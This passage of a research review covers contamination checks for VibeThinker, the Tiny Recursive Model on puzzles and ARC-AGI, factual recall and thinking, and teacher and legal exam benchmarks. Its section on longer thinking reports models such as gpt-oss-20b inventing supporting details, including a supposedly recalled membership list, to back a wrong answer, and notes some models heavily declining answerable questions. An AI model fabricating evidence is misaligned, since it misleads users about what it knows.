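*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of methods in which models learn from their own outputs, warns that two runs of the same model on AIME can differ by as much as 15 points. Weibo averaged 64 attempts per question on most of its mathematics tests, which removes most of that noise. Both VibeThinker models come from Qwen2.5, and the review recommends repeating results outside the Qwen family because some training methods appear to work on Qwen models but have no effect on Llama or OLMo models.

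Contamination is a particular concern with the Qwen2.5 family. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the remaining text exactly in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model reproduced any of a set of problems from May 2025, months after the Qwen model's release. The pretraining data for Qwen2.5-Math-7B therefore almost certainly included many MATH-500 problems. VibeThinker-1.5B started from a smaller model in the same series.

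Xu and colleagues reply that pretraining cannot explain their results on newer tests. Alibaba released the base model in September 2024, before the 2025 AIME. The base model scored 4.3 percent on that test, and VibeThinker-1.5B scored 74.4 percent. VibeThinker-1.5B's score was 6 points lower than on the 2024 AIME, while R1's was 10 points lower.

This reply rules out contamination in the base model but not in Weibo's own training data, which the company assembled after the 2025 AIME. Weibo deleted training examples that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question, but this filter can miss translated or reworded questions. For VibeThinker-3B, the researchers also had models rewrite existing problems to make new ones, and the teacher models may have been trained on recent competition problems. R1 came out before the 2025 AIME, so it could not have been trained on those questions.

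The best evidence against contamination comes from eight LeetCode programming contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026. VibeThinker-3B's training had ended before the contests, according to The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well*, so it could hardly have memorised the solutions. It passed all hidden tests on 123 of 128 submissions, one more than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and one fewer than Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

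The 128 submissions cover only 32 problems, though, because each contest had four problems and the model tried each one four times. In one contest, VibeThinker-3B and seven other models each passed 12 of 16 submissions, as would happen if they all failed every attempt at the same hard problem. Most of the other problems were easy for these models, so the ranking is a poor guide to which models are better at hard programming. For example, GLM-5 passed only 98 of the 128 submissions but beats VibeThinker-3B by 16 points on OJBench.

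The contests therefore make it unlikely that VibeThinker-3B's coding ability is mostly memorisation. They do not directly test its mathematics scores. The most useful check of those would be for independent testers to give all the models a new competition under the same conditions.

### A 7-million-parameter puzzle solver

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) shrinks the network much further by using it many times. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, built it at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal as a simpler version of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a 27-million-parameter network from the Singapore company Sapient. TRM has only two layers. It starts with a puzzle, a draft answer and a hidden state, which is a set of numbers that serves as working notes, and improves the draft in a loop:

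1. The network reads the puzzle, the draft and the hidden state, and updates the hidden state. It does this six times.
2. The same network reads the hidden state and the draft, and updates the draft.
3. It goes through both of these updates three times in total, which completes one improvement step.
4. It takes 16 improvement steps and returns the last draft.

In each improvement step, TRM runs its two-layer network 21 times, which is equivalent to 42 layers. Sixteen steps are equivalent to 672 layers, although the model stores the parameters of only two. Written reasoning also adds serial steps, but only one token at a time, whereas TRM updates every cell of the grid at once and can change any of them later.

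During training, a program compares the draft with the correct answer after every improvement step and adjusts the parameters. The network then continues from its current draft and hidden state, so it learns to improve whatever draft it has, including a wrong one.

The draft holds the network's current answer, so without a separate draft the hidden state must store that answer too. When Jolicoeur-Martineau merged the two, accuracy on hard Sudokus fell from 87.4 to 71.9 percent. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes a later design that drops the separate draft and instead feeds information from the start of each improvement step into every update, on the theory that the draft helps mainly by giving access to earlier steps.

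### TRM on Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI

Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate networks for Sudokus, mazes and ARC-AGI. Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, with two attempts allowed. The benchmark's developers made the puzzles easy for people and hard for AI, and the second version, ARC-AGI-2, is much harder for AI than the first.

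The table shows accuracy in percent. Attention suits large grids, while simpler layers that connect fixed positions work better on a 9-by-9 Sudoku.

| Model | Parameters | Hard Sudokus | Hard mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| TRM without attention | 5 to 19 million | 87.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
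| Network that predicts the answer directly | 27 million | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| o3-mini, high setting | not published | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.5 | 3.0 |

TRM was trained on 1,000 Sudokus and tested on 423,000 others. Its lead over R1 and o3-mini is weak evidence of better general reasoning, because it was trained on this kind of puzzle and they were not. The comparison with the direct-prediction network, which is larger and has no loop, is more useful. That network solved none of the Sudokus or mazes.

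A larger TRM with four layers scored 79.5 percent on Sudoku, compared with 87.4 percent for the smaller one. It made about half as many updates, so the computation was roughly equal. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that a larger network memorises the few training puzzles instead of learning to solve new ones, but has no theory to support this.

The training data contained many more than 1,000 examples, because each Sudoku appeared in 1,000 shuffled versions that still obeyed the rules, and each ARC-AGI puzzle appeared in up to 1,000 versions with different colours, rotations, reflections or positions. For ARC-AGI, the model also solved the versions of each test puzzle separately and gave the most common answer. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) found that a published copy of TRM scored 40.0 percent with this vote and 29.25 percent when it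 saw each puzzle once, in its original form.

### Refinement, data and puzzle labels

ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI, had already examined why HRM did so well. HRM's developers had reported 41 percent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. ARC Prize confirmed part of this claim, with HRM scoring 32 percent on puzzles that are not public and 2 percent on those of ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* then describes the effects of removing or changing parts of the system.

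HRM's developers had credited its performance to its two networks, a slow one for planning and a fast one for details, which they compared to processes in the brain. When the researchers replaced both with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score came within about 5 points of the original. Refinement made a much bigger difference. Revising the answer once raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.

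Most of this benefit came during training. When tested with a single pass, a model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with only one. Roye-Azar and colleagues found something similar in TRM, which reached 38.25 percent after its first recursion step and 40.5 percent after its last. On ARC-AGI, then, refinement seems to help mainly during training, with the trained model reaching most of its accuracy in the early steps. The Sudoku results do not show whether the same is true there, because Jolicoeur-Martineau changed the number of updates in training and testing together.

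Varied training data also mattered. ARC Prize found that training on 300 versions of each puzzle worked almost as well as training on 1,000, and that many versions in training helped more than many votes at the end.

When HRM and TRM solve an ARC-AGI puzzle, they receive only the new grid and a label identifying the puzzle. They learn what each label means during training, from the puzzle's example pairs, whereas a person would look at the examples and work out the rule while solving the puzzle. Developers must therefore include a test puzzle's examples, but not its answer, in the training data. When Roye-Azar and colleagues gave TRM a blank or incorrect label, its score fell from 40 percent to zero.

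These labels make the figure of 7 million parameters misleading for ARC-AGI. TRM stores each label as 512 learned numbers and has a separate label for every version of every puzzle. For the 960 puzzles in the ARC-AGI-1 training data, with 1,000 versions each, this adds up to about 490 million numbers, which the 7 million figure excludes. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that each label may act as a small stored program that the network runs, but they have not examined the labels' contents.

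Most of HRM's score also came from training on the test puzzles' examples. When ARC Prize trained it on those alone, without the 560 other puzzles, it still scored 31 percent, compared with 41 percent when trained on both. ARC Prize (2025) describes an even smaller network, CompressARC, which has 76,000 parameters and trains from scratch on one puzzle at a time. It solves 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on an ordinary graphics card.

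The largest models have since scored much higher. On ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize verified scores of 98 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 per puzzle, and 97.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, in July 2026. On ARC-AGI-2, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6 percent by December 2025, at $2.20 per puzzle. Some of that progress may reflect familiarity with the benchmark. ARC Prize noticed that a version of Gemini 3 used the correct ARC colour codes in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned ARC or its colours.

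Small recursive networks remained useful when budgets were limited. The winning entry in the 2025 ARC Prize contest, which limits computation, combined TRM-based components with a larger system. It scored 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per puzzle.

### What each model gave up

VibeThinker-3B accepts any text question, and its score of 93.4 percent on the instruction-following test IFEval suggests that it can still follow instructions after intensive reasoning training. It lost some accuracy on specialist science and the hardest programming problems. It also writes long solutions, and Xu and colleagues do not report the average number of tokens per answer, so its cost per answer is unknown.

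TRM cannot use language and has almost no generality. A network trained on Sudokus cannot solve a maze, and a new ARC-AGI puzzle requires more training. TRM also gives a single fixed answer to each grid, so it does not suit questions with several good answers. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* does mention a later design, GRAM, that makes the approach generative.

The two models also rely on different kinds of outside help. VibeThinker needed a pretrained model from Alibaba and solutions from stronger teacher models, so its low training cost depends on larger models that other developers paid for. TRM had no pretraining and no teacher, and training the ARC-AGI version took about three days on four GPUs. But people had to supply correct answers and decide which changes leave a puzzle's rule intact, such as rotating a grid or swapping its colours. These changes are easy to define for grids but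 much harder for a legal question or a short story.

A small model can still use a lot of computation. At the paper's settings, TRM runs its network 336 times per answer. On a 30-by-30 grid, that takes about 4 trillion FLOPs by the 2-FLOP rule, roughly what VibeThinker-3B uses to write 700 tokens. Voting over 1,000 versions of a puzzle raises the total to the equivalent of 700,000 tokens.

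## Recalling facts from memory

Unlike the questions in GPQA Diamond, a question such as "When was Hunan Normal University founded?" tests almost only recall, because nobody can work out the answer (1938) from other facts.

A model can get a factual question wrong because it never stored the fact or because it fails to retrieve a fact it did store. Thinking cannot fix the first kind of error, which should make up a larger share of small models' errors because they have room for fewer facts.

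### How much a model can store

Researchers estimate storage capacity in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites two estimates. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on synthetic facts and found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models.

A model with 3 billion parameters could therefore hold at most 6 to 10.8 billion bits, or 0.75 to 1.35 gigabytes. If a university could have opened in any of 500 years, its founding year takes about 9 bits (log₂ 500). Six billion bits would hold about 670 million founding years if the model stored nothing else, but it also has to store the names of the universities, the rules of several languages and whatever it uses for reasoning.

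Models usually learn far fewer facts than they could hold, because they have to see most facts many times to learn them. Lu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. They found that capacity grows in proportion to size, so a 3-billion-parameter model trained the same way would hold about 0.3 percent of Wikidata.

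These limits apply to the total amount of knowledge a small model can hold. A developer could still teach it a particular subject, such as a company's product catalogue, though this might displace other facts.

### Accuracy on obscure facts grows with size

Bojie Li, chief scientist of Pine AI, published *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* in April 2026 and later revised it. Its test of factual recall has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The easiest tier asks for the capital of Norway, and the hardest asks what the Bolshaya Khopa, a river in northern Russia, flows into. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions. The hard ones come from Wikidata and records of computer scientists, because a model cannot write questions about facts it does not know.

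Six reference models determine the tiers, from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters up to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs in the third tier, for example, if Qwen3 32B answers it correctly and Qwen2.5 7B does not. A model's score is its average accuracy over the seven tiers, after the removal of 89 ambiguous or faulty questions. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the best-fitting line is

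accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

The line's R-squared is 0.91, so size accounts for 91 percent of the variation in scores. The line predicts a score of 32 percent for a model with 3 billion parameters, 48 percent for 30 billion and 64 percent for 300 billion. A model would score 29 percent by answering every question in the two easiest tiers and no others, so a typical 3-billion-parameter model correctly answers few questions beyond those about common reference facts.

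For mixture-of-experts models, total size predicts the score better than active size does (R-squared 0.67 against 0.41). Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which uses about 4 billion parameters per token, scored 45.2 percent, compared with 47.0 percent for Gemma 4 31B, which uses all its parameters. Someone with enough memory for the whole mixture-of-experts model can therefore avoid most of the computation and lose little knowledge.

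Bojie Li also tested whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95 percent interval from −0.04 to 0.33 points. If factual knowledge followed the Densing Law, the gain would have been 1.29 points a month. Google's Gemma 3 27B, for example, scored 46.5 percent, and the newer Gemma 4 31B scored half a point more, although its larger size alone would predict a gain of about 1 point.

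The result rules out the Densing Law for these questions but is consistent with slow progress. A gain of 0.13 points a month has the same effect over a year as making the model about 27 percent larger. At the top of the interval, the yearly gain would equal an 84 percent increase in size, far less than the elevenfold increase the Densing Law predicts.

### How far to trust the link with size

Part of the link with model size may come from how Bojie Li chose the questions. Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one missed, on the grounds that such questions are usually ambiguous. This removed about 15 percent of the candidates.

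Suppose a small and a large reference model each know half of a set of facts, independently of each other. Then a quarter of the facts are known to both models, a quarter only to the small one, and a quarter only to the large one. Dropping the facts that only the small model knows raises the share that the large model knows from 50 to 67 percent and lowers the small model's share from 50 to 33 percent. This distortion is greatest for the reference models, but it can also affect models with similar training data. Four of the six reference models are Qwen models, and the set of 93 models includes many related to them.

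Bojie Li checked the fit by leaving out each model in turn and predicting its size from the others, and found an R-squared of 0.907. This check cannot remove the bias, because it uses the same questions each time.

Refusals could also hide progress, because the test counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1 percent, against 72.6 percent for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it declined to answer 85 percent of the fifth-tier questions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15 percent. If newer open models also decline more often, their scores may understate how much they can recall.

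The paper is a preprint by one author, who says that an AI coding agent did much of the work, including the experiments and the writing. *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) criticised the first version, including its code. That version took points off for wrong answers, but the code did not calculate the scores as the text described. The difference was enough to change GPT-5.5's estimated size from 4.9 trillion to 1.5 trillion parameters. The revision removes the discrepancy by no longer penalising wrong answers.

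SimpleQA scores also support the main findings. The benchmark did not use the size-based filter, yet the scores developers published for ten open models show a similar link with size (R-squared 0.90). At fixed size, scores rose by only 0.03 points a month, compared with about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond. Ten models are too few to be conclusive, but the difference is consistent with the hypothesis Weibo's researchers proposed for VibeThinker, that reasoning needs fewer parameters than broad knowledge.

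What a model knows depends on more than its size. A model seems to learn a fact only if enough of its training text states it. Many texts mention a famous bridge, for example, but few say when it opened. Among Wikidata entries with pages in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models got the name right 73 percent of the time and the founding year only 47 percent.

### Telling missing facts from inaccessible ones

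*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* scores answers, so it cannot show whether a model that fails lacks the fact or cannot retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) designed a test to distinguish the two. They wrote ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, then collected eight answers to every question from 13 models.

To find out whether a model had stored a fact, Calderon and colleagues gave it the Wikipedia text up to just before the fact. The model either completed the sentence or answered a direct question about it, with thinking off. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the answers to either task were right.

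They then asked four questions without the passage. Two followed the direction of the original text, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two reversed it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as known only if the model usually got all four right.

By these measures, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 percent without thinking. Thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. With thinking, models also sometimes answered correctly about facts that had failed the storage test, perhaps by inferring them from related facts.

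The difference between storing a fact and recalling it was clearest for rare facts. In the best models, the share of rare facts stored was within a few points of the share of popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. Thinking helped most with rare facts and reverse questions.

However, the recall test is stricter than the storage test, which exaggerates the problem of recall. Suppose a model has an independent 90 percent chance of passing each question in either test. It would pass at least one of the two storage questions for 99 percent of facts but all four recall questions for only 66 percent. A third of the facts would then look inaccessible, although the model is equally good at both kinds of question. If thinking raised the chance of passing each recall question to 95 percent, thinking would appear to recover nearly half of those facts.

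Multiple-choice results give separate evidence that models sometimes fail to recall facts they have stored. Models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but no worse when they only had to pick it from a list. They had apparently stored enough to recognise answers they could not produce.

Larger models in the study had stored more facts but were not always better at recalling them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reports consistent results. Thinking raised scores by an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of settings, with the largest gains in the third and fourth tiers and no gain in the seventh, where most models had probably never stored the facts.

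### Why thinking helps with single facts

About 90 percent of SimpleQA questions ask for a single fact, so breaking a problem into steps cannot explain much of the gain on that benchmark. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for other explanations by switching thinking on and off in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B and sampling up to 100 answers to each question.

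Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, and the gain often grew with more attempts. For Qwen3-32B on a corrected version of SimpleQA, thinking nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. Questions labelled as needing several steps did not clearly benefit more than simple ones.

A high pass@100 can partly reflect guessing. A model that picks at random from 500 possible years has an 18 percent chance of hitting the right one within 100 attempts. Thinking might therefore raise pass@100 just by making the guesses more varied. Guessing is a less likely explanation on the other set, EntityQuestions, because Gekhman and colleagues chose questions with many possible answers. Thinking also improved single-attempt accuracy.

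Researchers tested two mechanisms by which reasoning might improve recall in Gemini 2.5 Flash. One is extra computation, regardless of what the model writes. To test this, they replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 20.6 percent with thinking off to 26.2 percent with the repeated sentence on SimpleQA, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on EntityQuestions.

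Gemini might do better in thinking mode just because it had more training in that mode. To check this, the researchers compared repeating the sentence with writing it only once. Repeating it worked better, so the extra computation helped. On SimpleQA, however, the benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens and then shrank. Filler text did not match real reasoning at any length.

The other mechanism is factual priming, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve. Someone trying to remember Australia's capital might first think of its large cities and purpose-built capitals, and then of Canberra. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts Gemini had written in its reasoning and removed any statement that gave away the answer. When they added the remaining facts to the question and turned thinking off, the model regained most of the pass@k improvement from thinking.

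Priming is also risky because the model supplies the related facts itself and may invent some of them. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts with a search engine and found that reasoning with invented facts was more likely to end in a wrong answer. Obscure questions could lead to both invented facts and wrong answers, so the invented facts may not cause all the wrong answers. In a simulation, choosing reasoning without invented facts raised accuracy, but doing so in practice would require a way to check every fact.

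### Turning thinking on and making it longer

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, measured the effects of thinking at all and of thinking for longer. They tested models on SimpleQA and FRAMES without letting them look anything up. FRAMES questions, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died, combine several facts.

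The table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly and incorrectly with thinking off and on. The models declined to answer the rest. For the two GPT-5 models, "off" means the minimal setting and "on" means low effort.

| Model | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, wrong | FRAMES, right | FRAMES, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 14.6 → 64.9 | 10.4 → 15.4 |
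| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 22.0 → 47.1 | 61.9 → 30.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 16.9 → 32.8 | 25.1 → 25.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 50.4 → 52.8 | 42.0 → 37.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 8.6 → 18.3 | 37.0 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 8.3 → 17.0 | 64.3 → 37.4 |

With thinking on, GPT-5 doubled its SimpleQA score, partly because it attempted 56 percent of the questions instead of 45 percent. It also gave fewer wrong answers, so thinking must have done more than make it guess more often. Its 50-point gain on FRAMES is a poor measure of better recall because it declined 75 percent of the questions with thinking off.

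The two small Qwen models scored slightly lower on SimpleQA with thinking, but the drops are within the range of chance for a sample of 800 questions. Both roughly doubled their scores on FRAMES. Thinking can help a small model combine facts it has stored, even when the model lacks the obscure facts needed for SimpleQA.

Gekhman and colleagues concluded that less capable models benefit more from thinking, which seems to contradict these results. They measured gains relative to the score with thinking off, so a rise from 10 to 20 percent counts as twice the gain of a rise from 40 to 60 percent. They also gave extra weight to scores with many attempts. Their weakest model had 32 billion parameters, so it had probably stored many more facts than Qwen3-8B.

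Zhao and colleagues then lengthened the reasoning of 14 models that already reasoned before answering. They raised the effort setting or token budget where a model had one, and otherwise added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop. For most models, accuracy did not improve consistently. OpenAI's o4-mini generated more than eight times as many tokens with almost no change in its scores. GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort but nothing more at high effort. Gemini 2.5 gained over 6 points on SimpleQA when its budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the smallest budgets had cut its reasoning short.

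Turning thinking on is different from prolonging it. With thinking off, a model has to answer immediately, so even a few hundred tokens of thinking give it a first chance to recall related facts. Turning thinking on also switches the model to a mode in which it may have been trained differently. A model that is already thinking has usually recalled what it can by the time it stops, so making it continue mostly leads it to reconsider the same candidate answers or make new guesses.

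Zhao and colleagues also derived a limit that applies however long a model thinks. Suppose a fact has m equally likely answers, nothing else helps to infer it, and the model's parameters hold I bits of information about it. Then

chance of a correct answer ≤ (I + 1) / log₂ m

If a founding year has 500 possible values, a model with no information about it can be right at most 11 percent of the time, and one with 4 bits at most 56 percent. The limit is loose, since a blind guess would be right only 0.2 percent of the time. The limit implies that GPT-5's gain on SimpleQA came from information already in its parameters. It does not apply when a model can search for the answer.

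### When longer thinking produces more false answers

Longer thinking often made models hallucinate more, which here means giving a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b.

Most of the new errors, including 95 percent of those by gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, came from questions that the model had previously declined. One such question was when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of an AI association (the correct answer is 1993). At low effort, gpt-oss-20b went through several possible years and then declined to answer. At high effort, it answered 2005 and cited a membership list supposedly recalled from memory.

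Zhao and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, in which the model invents details to support its first guess. They also found that wrong answers first appeared 17 percent of the way through the reasoning at high effort, compared with 46 percent at low effort. This is weak evidence that the model commits to an answer earlier, because the high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long and the wrong answer probably came after more tokens.

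Longer thinking instead made some models more likely to decline to answer. Grok-3 mini's rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA was 4.4 percentage points lower at high effort, but in 93 percent of the cases where it avoided an earlier error, it did so by declining to answer. Qwen3-8B also declined more often when Zhao and colleagues turned thinking on. Its wrong answers fell from 77 to 30 percent, which is useful to anyone relying on the model, although it recalled no more facts than before.

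Majority voting reduced wrong answers more reliably. All five models hallucinated less with 15 attempts instead of one. The rate fell by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and by more than 15 for DeepSeek's distilled 14-billion-parameter model. Accuracy hardly changed for most of the models, because the vote usually replaced a wrong answer with "I don't know." When a model guesses, its answers tend to differ between attempts, so "I don't know" can get the most votes.

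These rates depend heavily on the instructions. Zhao and colleagues told most models to answer only when sure, but omitted that instruction for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which would otherwise have declined over 80 percent of the questions. When they also omitted it for Qwen3-8B, more than 90 percent of its answers were wrong. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing one model across settings than for judging which model is most reliable.

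### Training models to recall

Most reasoning training uses mathematics and code, so models may not have learned how best to search their own memory. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) first compared answers with and without reasoning on TriviaQA, which contains general trivia questions, and Natural Questions, which comes from real Google searches. The table shows scores in percent.

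| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2 → 60.1 | 24.6 → 30.7 | 25.9 → 80.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4 → 55.1 | 23.1 → 28.0 | 71.6 → 85.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8 → 12.7 | 6.8 → 7.4 | 65.5 → 64.9 |

Reasoning added 14 to 15 points on TriviaQA for the two larger models but less than 1 point for the smallest, which DeepSeek built on a mathematics model. The smallest model's MATH score was the same with or without a separate thinking section, but reasoning may still help it there, because Ma and Hewitt blocked only that section and the model could still write its working in the answer.

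Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised scores on the two factual tests by another 0.8 points on average. On MATH, it slightly lowered the scores of all three models in the table. Ma and Hewitt took this as a sign that the models had already learned to reason well about mathematics but not about facts.

They then trained GPT-OSS-20B by reinforcement learning on TriviaQA questions, which raised its score on new TriviaQA questions from 60.1 to 70.0 percent. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct reasoning raised the score only to 63.8 percent. Reinforcement learning helped less on other tests, raising the score from 30.7 to 34.9 percent on Natural Questions and from 25.5 to 27.6 percent on HotpotQA, whose questions combine two or more facts.

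On SimpleQA, the score rose only from 3.5 to 4.1 percent, which was not statistically significant. The model had probably stored few of those facts, so better retrieval could not help much. Some of the TriviaQA gain may also have come from learning what kind of answer trivia questions usually have. The model's average reasoning length grew only from 94 to 107 tokens with training. When the trained model corrected an earlier error, it often reached the right answer sooner, without reasoning in more depth.

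## Writing, teaching and law

Lesson plans, essays and legal opinions have no single correct answer, so people or other models have to judge them. Epoch AI found that reasoning hardly changed scores on a creative-writing benchmark. This could mean that reasoning does not help with writing, or that the judge missed the improvement. Professional exams are useful because they mix open tasks with questions that have an answer key.

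### Exams for teachers

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models*, collected 10,012 questions from exams for new teachers in the United States, China and India. The questions cover general knowledge, principles of teaching, and how to teach particular subjects. Most have a fixed answer, but 1,145 require essays, interview answers or written lesson demonstrations. Two large models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, score these against lists of marking criteria. On a sample of 500 answers, the models' combined scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with education experts' scores.

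Li and colleagues compared Qwen3.6-35B with thinking on and off on 20 groups of questions, sorted by country and subject. Thinking raised the score in 18 groups. On American mathematics questions, it added 26.1 points and 3,831 characters of output. Scores fell in the other two groups, which both test judgement about teaching. They fell by 2.1 points on Chinese questions about principles of teaching, despite 4,491 extra characters, and by 1.7 points on the Chinese structured interview, despite 5,216. On American questions about principles of teaching, thinking added only 0.9 points.

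Losses this small could easily be chance. If thinking changes the result on 10 percent of n questions and is equally likely to help or hurt, the typical chance difference is √(0.10/n), or 1.4 points for 500 questions and 1.0 for 1,000. A loss of 2.1 points would be hard to distinguish from noise with 500 questions and borderline with 1,000. These were also the two worst results out of 20, and some groups will do badly by luck. The interview scores also include the judges' errors, and 1.7 percent is only about two-thirds of a point on the 40-point interview rubric. Li and colleagues report no margins of error for the group differences.

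Their overall results raise a further problem. The table shows scores in percent with thinking off and on.

| Model | United States | China | India | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 78.2 → 89.8 | 83.9 → 87.0 | 65.0 → 76.3 | 76.3 → 83.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 80.0 → 88.2 | 87.3 → 90.6 | 69.5 → 81.6 | 79.8 → 87.1 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 84.1 → 91.3 | 90.7 → 92.5 | 76.9 → 88.1 | 84.8 → 90.8 |
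| Qwen3.6 27B | 86.9 → 95.7 | 91.6 → 92.9 | 78.4 → 87.0 | 86.2 → 91.4 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 85.9 → 86.6 | 90.7 → 90.8 | 77.1 → 76.6 | 85.1 → 85.2 |

Qwen3.6 35B, the model in the group comparison, gained almost nothing overall, while the other four models gained 5 to 8 points. The only two groups that lost points were Chinese, so every Indian group should have gained, yet the Indian average fell. These two results can't both come from the same answers to the same questions, so one of them probably comes from a different or faulty run.

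The Qwen3.5 models give better evidence because the pattern repeats across sizes. Thinking added 4.5 to 10.8 points on general knowledge and 4.0 to 7.9 on teaching particular subjects, with smaller gains for larger models. On principles of teaching, the effect was between −1.3 and +1.3 points at every size. Thinking therefore seems to improve judgement about teaching very little, but there is only weak evidence that it harms it.

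The exams also show a difference between reasoning and knowledge in small models. Qwen3.6 27B scored 100 percent on American mathematics, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, scored 95.7 percent. On Indian language arts, Qwen3.6 27B scored 82.0 percent, almost 17 points below the best model.

### Legal reasoning

Law students learn to work through a case in four steps: identify the issue, find the rule, apply it to the facts and draw a conclusion. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used these steps to break down 1,389 Chinese documents on insider trading. With help from a language model, legal experts recorded an average of 43 details per case, such as dates, amounts and what the trader knew.

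Some of this work is much like applying rules. A model can check one by one whether information was secret, whether the trader knew it and whether the trade came before publication. Calculating the illegal profit is arithmetic. Finding the right statute depends on recall, while inferring intentions from circumstantial evidence or choosing a fair penalty requires judgement. Written steps should help most with the rule checks and the arithmetic, but the benchmark's overall scores combine these with the other tasks.

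Yu and colleagues tested 19 models with two prompts, a plain one and one that listed steps designed by experts, from how the inside information arose to the penalty. They measured the share of the experts' details that each answer matched. DeepSeek-R1 also graded the logic of each answer as A, B or C, worth 1, 0.5 and 0 points. The table gives both scores in percent for each prompt.

| Model | Kind | Match with experts | Grade from DeepSeek-R1 |
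|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer-LLM | Legal | 45.9 → 52.6 | 27.7 → 65.2 |
| GPT-4o | General | 66.1 → 71.8 | 68.5 → 89.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General | 53.5 → 58.9 | 58.1 → 79.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Reasoning | 51.7 → 50.1 | 73.5 → 53.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | General | 65.7 → 62.3 | 80.0 → 68.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 65.8 → 58.6 | 94.8 → 62.7 |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 65.7 → 55.5 | 93.7 → 59.9 |
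| o3-mini | Reasoning | 63.6 → 67.4 | 82.9 → 84.5 |

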